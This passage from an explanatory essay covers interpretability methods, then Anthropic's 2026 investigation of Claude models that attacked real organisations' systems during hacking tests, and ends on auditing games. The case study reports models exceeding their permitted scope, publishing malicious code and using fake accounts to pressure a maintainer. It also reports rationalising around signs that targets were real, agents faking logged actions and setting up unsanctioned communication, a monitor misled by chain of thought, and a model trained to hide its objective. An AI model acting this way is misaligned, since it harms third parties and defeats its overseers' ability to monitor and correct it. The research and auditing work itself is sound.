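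Two other methods were misleading in a less obvious way. The bird in the original photograph was still visible in their maps after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply their results by the image itself. But these maps also mark each pixel as counting for or against the answer, and those signs stopped matching those in the original maps almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

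Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on images with shuffled labels, which a model can learn only by memorising. In their medical example, if a model's explanations stay the same after it is retrained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, those explanations can't have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method that fails such a control on some images may still work on others. A photograph of a single bird may contain little else for any map to highlight. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the control.

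SAEs have had a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open language models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. Another model then labelled a sample of the features and tested the labels on new text. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

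Random models can have readable features because text already has structure. A feature that responds only to the word "district" is easy to label, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the readability score didn't measure this change. An investigator therefore learns little from finding a feature for the word "district". A feature that responds to many different signs of a poor neighbourhood is better evidence that the model learned something.

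Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) without changing the language model. In one version, they set the features' directions at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the rest of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs.

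They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what the SAEs found. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs accounted for 71 percent of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the rare features.

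### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 1,000 spots that do nothing and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass.

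In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest mistakes in interpretability research. Researchers may also claim something they didn't measure, for example by concluding that a model uses a property because a probe can read it from the model's internals. Even the best explanation of the kind they are looking for may fit badly, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.

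Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They should then report how uncertain it is and compare it with what the same method finds in systems that lack the supposed mechanism. If they compare it with *B* randomised models, the p-value is

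p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose the investigator's probe reads ethnic background from the bank model's activations with 92 percent accuracy. She makes 20 copies of the model with random weights and trains a new probe on each. If none reaches 92 percent, *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If three do, *p* is 4/21, or 19 percent, and the original result could easily have come from a model that had learned nothing.

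Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. When the probes were used to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies.

The other layers could still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is in the words themselves and even a random network passes some of it on. The control measures what the trained model adds. In the bank's case, a surname on the form may reveal an applicant's ethnic background so clearly that a probe can read it from a random model too. The real model could still use that information to reject people, and the bank can't rule this out by showing that the probe does no better on its model than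 on a random one.

These controls often take little compute, because an investigator can shuffle the labels, scramble one block of layers or randomly rotate the activations without retraining the model. But Méloux and colleagues call removing such false findings "a low bar".

### How faithful is a circuit?

Some explanations attribute a behaviour to a circuit, a small part of the model consisting of certain components and the connections between them. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Suppose *m* is the average logit difference between "Reject" and "Approve" on a set of clear rejections. Arora and colleagues use this definition:

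faithfulness = (m of circuit alone − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of full model − m with everything ablated)

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no working parts. The same circuit can get very different scores, as in this invented example:

| | Ablated parts set to their averages | Ablated parts set to zero |
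|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Circuit alone | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Faithfulness | 2.8 ÷ 3.5 = 0.8 | 1.8 ÷ 4.5 = 0.4 |

The model, the circuit and the applications are the same in both tests. But averages preserve whatever all the applications have in common, such as the instruction to answer with one of two words. Zeros remove this too, so the circuit has to do more by itself. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Explaining why the model gives a verdict at all requires a different test from explaining which verdict it gives.

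Miller and colleagues' main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name, calculated by dividing one logit difference by the other without subtracting a baseline. Miller and colleagues varied how they replaced activations outside the circuit, whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and at which tokens they did so. Depending on the combination, the score ranged from below zero to above 100 percent.

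The score also varied widely between sentences. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual ones. A bank could have the same problem if a circuit reproduced its model's average decision but not its decision about a particular applicant.

Another choice is which connections to keep. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all of each chosen component's outgoing connections, rather than only those in the circuit, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

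An imprecise faithfulness score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly, but sometimes the worse circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

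Setting the ablated parts to zero could make the score much less reliable. Geng and colleagues compared altered versions of a known circuit on a task where the model had to complete a range of years so that the second was later than the first. When they replaced the ablated parts with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4 percent of pairs. When they used zeros, this happened in 53.4 percent of pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate.

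Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the artificial conditions that ablation creates. A circuit may score well because it works with the replaced signals, even if it behaves differently in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96. Their own standard has a similar weakness because they also measured accuracy with the rest of the model replaced. They also found wrong rankings on InterpBench, a benchmark of small models whose computations researchers already know.

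A high score also doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. Other components may do the same job if the circuit fails, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure of how much performance drops when researchers disable the circuit. It notes that MIB, a recent benchmark for methods that find circuits, summarises faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. This avoids relying on one convenient size, but a circuit can still be sufficient without being necessary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways and reports several kinds of ablation separately. If the investigator's circuit scored 0.8 with averages and 0.4 with zeros, she should report both scores and explain what each measures.

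### Many explanations for one network

Even perfect scores may not show which explanation is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). There are several ways to calculate this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

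The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could examine every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 ways. Interventions on the matching neurons had exactly the effects that the algorithms predicted.

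Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence would allow only one value. The explanation of this network wasn't identifiable. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

To claim that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to which steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows mathematically that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network perfectly. The paper reports near-perfect fits even with random networks, because the mapping itself supplied the algorithm.

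One reply is to allow only simple mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, so limiting the search to weighted sums may lose little. But most current methods look for weighted sums, so they might miss other representations. Méloux and colleagues also found, in their tiny networks, that simplicity doesn't always select one explanation.

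Better experiments can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit a model's behaviour equally well. The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, A alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and B does the same if A is set to zero. Both one-component explanations are therefore perfectly faithful and equally simple. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, and the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0. The corresponding experiment on B rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Only the explanation with both components predicts both results correctly. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

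Some of the competing explanations may also be less different than they look. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five open models. Circuits extracted with rare words differed from those extracted with common words, which suggested that the models handled the two differently. But circuits extracted with one kind of word also worked on the other, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The different circuits apparently described the same mechanism. This is a good answer to worries about differing circuits, but it doesn't address the fact that two different algorithms can fit one network.

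*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether there should be a single true explanation. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of molecules, cells and organs without choosing between them. In the loan case, "because of her district" and "because a feature for poor neighbourhoods was active" can both be true at different levels of detail. But Méloux and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and compared only explanations at the same level with the same purpose. Two different sequences of logical steps in the same few neurons can't both correctly describe what the network does.

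On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to support correct predictions and successful interventions. This seems right for many purposes. The bank doesn't need to know which of 45,500 equivalent descriptions is true if they all imply the same decisions and the same remedy. But it needs to know whether the model uses the district as a proxy for savings or for ethnic background, because the difference could matter in court. So the investigator should look for an experiment that distinguishes these two explanations, and report both if she can't find one.

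### Proposed standards of evidence

Several recent papers propose rules for what researchers should show before they claim to have found a cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applies such rules to models' explanations of their own answers. The study gave four models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

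A model might leave the expert out of its explanation even though information about the expert influenced how it wrote that explanation. To find out, one has to look inside. Eftekharizadeh warns against treating four findings as equivalent: that the information is present, that certain components seem important, that altering them changes the output, and that the model uses this particular information. The proposed measure subtracts the effect of a carefully matched control:

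specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control intervention

The control should come from the same procedure as the real intervention, but with the relevant information removed. In the loan case, the investigator would derive one pattern from applications correctly labelled "poor district" or "rich district" and another from the same applications with the labels shuffled, then steer the model with each. If the real pattern changed the logit difference by 1.0 and the shuffled one changed it by 0.7, only the difference of 0.3 could be evidence about districts.

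A pattern fitted to scrambled labels was a much stricter control than a random pattern. In Eftekharizadeh's most promising case, a pattern tracked the expert's choice very closely, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random pattern with similar geometry. But a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness used random features as their control, so some of the effect the researchers attributed to evaluation awareness could still have come from how they constructed the patterns.

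Eftekharizadeh also fixed the layers, measures and decision rules before looking at the final test data, and analysed those data only once. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying layers until one worked. None of the three main models' results met the standard. A fourth model passed one test, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which weakens the result. A failed test means only that the explanation is "not established", because the model may use the information in a way the experiment didn't cover.

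Gauderis and colleagues propose that an explanation of a component should let someone reconstruct what the component does, within a chosen margin of error. Calling it "a mathematical function" is true but useless, because that description doesn't allow reconstruction. Among explanations that meet the requirement, they prefer the shortest. This stops researchers from simplifying an explanation by leaving out what matters. However, how short an explanation seems depends partly on what the reader already knows.

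### Building models that explain themselves

Developers could avoid the difficulty of verifying explanations of a finished model by building models whose workings people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She points out that an explanation that agreed with a model in every respect would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also denies that readable models usually have to be less accurate, at least for data in meaningful columns, such as age and income.

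A loan application is close to that kind of data. The bank could use a table that gives 3 points for debts above 40 percent of income and 2 points for a payment missed in the past three years, and reject anyone with 4 or more. The applicant, who owes about 24 percent of her income and missed one payment two years ago, would score 2 and get her loan. The table could still be unfair, for example if it gave points for living in a certain district, but anyone who read it could see that. A bank that cares about explanations should therefore ask whether it needs a language model for this job.

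A table of points cannot write a letter or hold a conversation, so researchers have tried to make language models easier to understand. In 2025 OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, were much smaller than those in ordinary models. But these models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability.

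*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits how many neurons can be active at once. A small OpenAI model described 100 of the sparse model's neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would have given 50 percent. This is a large improvement in readability, but Heap and colleagues showed that such scores can also be high for SAE features of a model that has learned nothing.

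The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained it to use labelled concepts. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the output, the model expresses its activations as a sum of labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder, so the logit of every possible token is also a sum of contributions from each. If such a model judged loans, the logit for "Reject" might get 1.1 from "poor neighbourhood", 0.4 from "debt" and 0.5 from the remainder, totalling 2.0. Anyone could remove the 1.1 and see what the model would have answered without it.

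The extra part makes up 4 percent of the model's weights, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 percent in the largest models. In their experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss of performance stayed small and didn't grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These drawbacks are modest, but it is unknown whether the pattern would hold for a model like Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many weights.

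The sum is exact only for the last step. It shows how much "poor neighbourhood" contributed to the verdict, but an ordinary network with many layers still computes how strongly that concept is active. The label could also be too narrow. If the concept became active for applicants with certain surnames as well as for certain districts, the explanation would list "poor neighbourhood" even though the model was partly responding to ethnic background. An investigator could discover this only by testing the model, for example by changing the surname, keeping the district the same and checking whether the concept's contribution of 1.1 changes.

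## One investigation from start to finish: why Claude models attacked real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. These were ordinary language models, not designed to be readable, so Anthropic had to work out afterwards why they had attacked real systems. It published an explanation that month and withdrew part of it in September. Both versions of the explanation depend on whether the models believed they were in a simulation.

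### The incidents

The tests were exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact they could reach the internet, because of a configuration error in a test environment built by an outside company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

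- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs and took information about its users.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

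Anthropic's July report relied on the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly held a false belief, and that the main fault was in how people had set up the tests, not in the models' alignment. The exception was Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on.

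Critics objected that a chain of thought can be misleading. They asked whether Anthropic had looked at the activations, or tested whether inserting a remark that the target seemed real would stop the attack. By September Anthropic had tried versions of both. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic regrets having made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames the attacks on two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify what one is already doing, and recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

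### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. Anthropic found only three places where its chain of thought clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet, about 1 percent of the cases it counted. In 72 percent, the model described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27 percent it did not address whether it was real. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from a real system.

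So the model could recognise the evidence, but during the run it hardly ever did. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had a direct question to answer, and they hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access. A participant who is told that everything in an exercise is simulated should expect some lifelike details.

Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The probability that it is on the real internet rises from 1 to about 9 percent, so "probably a simulation" is still the right conclusion. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 50 percent, and a third to 91 percent. Mythos 5 saw many more than three. They weren't fully independent, since an elaborate simulation would produce many such signs at once,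 but the model never systematically tested whether it was in one. Its reasons for dismissing the signs were also poor. For example, it treated the systems' correct 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, another Claude model that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour, and it could mislead a human investigator in the same way. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could see only the actions and their results.

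### Asking the model in the middle of the run

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. By then the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real, so the evidence can't explain why it acknowledged the possibility less often.

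The form in which the model received its own history seems to have affected how often it acknowledged possible harm. Twice during the run, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary so that the model could continue. After the first summary, these acknowledgements dropped to almost nothing, and after the second they jumped to about 40 percent.

The model also wrote that harm was possible in more cases when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27 percent, compared with 13 percent otherwise). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. That is plausible, but Anthropic says the effect isn't large, and telling a model that its answer is private may also suggest that there is something to confess.

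When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

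### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, giving it reasons to doubt this should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by editing transcripts just before the model committed to its plan, adding clues that the system was real, such as details of a genuine security certificate, and then resampling what followed. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the share in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. In one continuation it wrote that the system looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

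This is the best evidence against the July explanation. Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its behaviour at that point didn't noticeably depend on whether it had just written that the target might be real. The result also fits five passages in the original run where the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them.

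When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 percent of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead, although the assessment's opening summary says that the model stood down. The model apparently continued unless it was certain that the target was real, whereas a careful person would have stopped if it might be.

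The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When one, two or three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55, 45 and 40 percent of cases, respectively. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, which may also have biased how it read new evidence.

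These experiments share a weakness. Each began partway through a transcript in which the model had already left its intended environment, so the model may have persisted partly because it was continuing a pattern in the text.

### What the internal readings showed

Anthropic used two tools to compare Mythos 5's statements with its activations. The NLA describes an activation in English. The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with a typical activation for a particular word. To make the template for "perhaps", researchers average a model's activations just before "perhaps" across a large collection of text. If a new activation closely resembles this average, "perhaps" gets a high score, even if the model then writes something else.

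In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, T-lens scores for words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 percent of tokens, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such words. This suggests the model was slightly more uncertain than it expressed, but the T-lens only scores single words and can't show what the uncertainty was about. The model may have doubted that the environment was simulated, or only that its next command would work.

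The model explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19 percent) the NLA's text indicated that something was real. But "real" is ambiguous. One text described a cryptocurrency wallet as real and funded, which could also be true of a working wallet inside a game. It would help to know how often NLAs produce such texts when a model really is in a simulation, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

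Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4 percent), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only reflect the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

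Anthropic considers these findings weak evidence, inconclusive on their own, that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. NLAs can confabulate, and both tools are hard to interpret. Anthropic also used the tools only to read the model's activations, not to change them.

### Which methods Anthropic trusted

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and internal readings, which are sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation.

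This ranking is surprising after the July mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its two preferred methods only work if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which was in doubt here. Long experience with a method doesn't make the model's reports more reliable. The chain of thought does reliably show what the model wrote, and this was enough to reveal that it had considered that the attack might be real and then dismissed the idea. But without resampling, Anthropic wouldn't have known that making the model doubt the simulation didn't change its behaviour.

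Language models also graded most of the results, because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons where the same grader scored both conditions, as in the resampling experiments, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both scores. An isolated figure such as 79 percent is less certain.

### The other two models

Anthropic studied the research model and Opus 4.7 with the same methods, and got different answers.

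| | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it usually wrote about its targets | Simulated | Part of a simulated copy of the internet | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence it treated as real during the run | About 1% | 31% | Not reported |
| The same evidence judged real in isolation | 79% | 66% | Not reported |
| What stopped it | An explicit notice or a fresh reminder of the limits | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Clear notices that it had no permission |

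The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. The percentages in the table come from that period. It reached the wrong conclusion, and did so again in 75 percent of replays. When asked afterwards, it always acknowledged at least some bias in its reasoning.

In July Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. Resampling made it look more like luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations from the same point. If every further ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack might have gone on indefinitely.

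What this model wrote about its situation could influence what it did. It stopped every time when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, in 14 percent of cases with a neutral opening, and never with a statement that the environment was simulated. When the instructions let it end an impossible task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

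The NLA evidence of rationalisation is thin for this model too. In 210 answers, the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. The NLA repeatedly described 10 of these as rationalisations, and found nothing similar in answers where the model chose to stop. Those answers could be a useful control, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. If there were only 15, for example, the chance of finding no rationalisations among them would be about 48 percent even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

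Opus 4.7 didn't think it was in a simulation. When asked, it said that its target was a real company 89 percent of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75 percent of the time. Adding a business record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's site (67 percent of continuations, compared with 69 percent without the record). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read pages or data. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it questioned this in only 1.5 percent of replays.

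Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and studied it in less depth. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that never described its environment as simulated. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic then searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning. Mythos 5 had practised many tasks for rewards, and in some of them it had persuaded itself that it could ignore a rule, typically by deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the grader would check only the result. A classifier found such reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's attempts early in this training and 2.0 percent late in it. If the rewards had been teaching the model to reason this way, the rate would probably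 have risen.

The researchers also looked for cases more like the incident. In about 0.025 percent of attempts, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the website or program was simulated. Most of these cases came from a small group of computer tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as intended. The model was right that these were simulated. Anthropic suggests that, because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure.

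Anthropic did find one training decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them on exercises that rewarded accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found that version much more usable and partly because the company suspected the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

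A later experiment supports this. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same halfway point on a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average was 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the wider training. This is good evidence that more of this training would have reduced the problem. It doesn't explain where the biased reasoning came from, and Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

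Anthropic therefore answered the question about the input best of the three that "why" covers. It knows which notices and reminders would have stopped each model, and how reliably. It has a partial answer about training, and it made the least progress on what inside the models connected the evidence to the attacks.

### Outside investigations

A separate incident occurred in July, when UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted.

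Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model in simulated versions of that test. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This supports Anthropic's finding that the model's stated doubts had little effect on its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

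The simulated tests are limited because a model that calls its targets simulated is correct. Anthropic ran its own version and counted severely harmful actions in 82 percent of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

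METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently. Anthropic promised it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. In October, it published a review of another Anthropic document, the company's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on that report, so their review isn't an independent check of the explanation for the attacks.

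METR had already investigated another incident that July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. They also found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91 pages, and argues that readings of the model's internals would have provided evidence that didn't depend on what the agents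 wrote. The criticism is reasonable, although Henry concedes that the tools for studying such long episodes are still immature.

### What Mythos 5 may have believed

Anthropic's experiments don't show what Mythos 5 believed, and the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The results fit at least three explanations.

The model may have sincerely taken the environment for a simulation, because its instructions, its task and its own earlier text all pushed it towards that conclusion. This would explain why fresh copies without that history judged the evidence so differently, but not why the model was just as likely to continue after writing that the target might be real.

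Alternatively, the model may have registered that the internet was probably real and written that it wasn't because this allowed it to continue. Its franker answers in private notes and the NLA's texts both suggest this, but they are the weakest parts of the evidence. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Another possibility is that the model had no settled belief, and each answer depended on the question and the text before it. This would be the simplest explanation for why its answers contradicted one another and changed when software summarised the transcript. If so, the question of whether it believed it was in a simulation has no single answer for the whole run.

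An intervention could help decide between these accounts. Researchers could steer Mythos 5's activations towards "real environment" without changing the text, much as Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness. If this stopped the attacks and a matched control didn't, the model's internal representation of its situation would have affected its behaviour even though its written doubts did not. Anthropic doesn't report such an experiment. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on the result, because Mythos 5 often carried on after writing that its target might be real.

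## What inspection adds to behavioural testing, and how much weight it can bear

Nobody knows what Claude Mythos 5 believed, so its case can't show which methods of investigation give the right answer. To compare methods, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours or motives they already know. In an auditing game, they train a hidden behaviour or motive into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what was hidden, and count how often the investigators find it with different tools.

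### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate for soup. Part of a chatbot's training uses a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues gave this version of Haiku a hidden motive, which was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages:

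1. The model read invented documents about a non-existent Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

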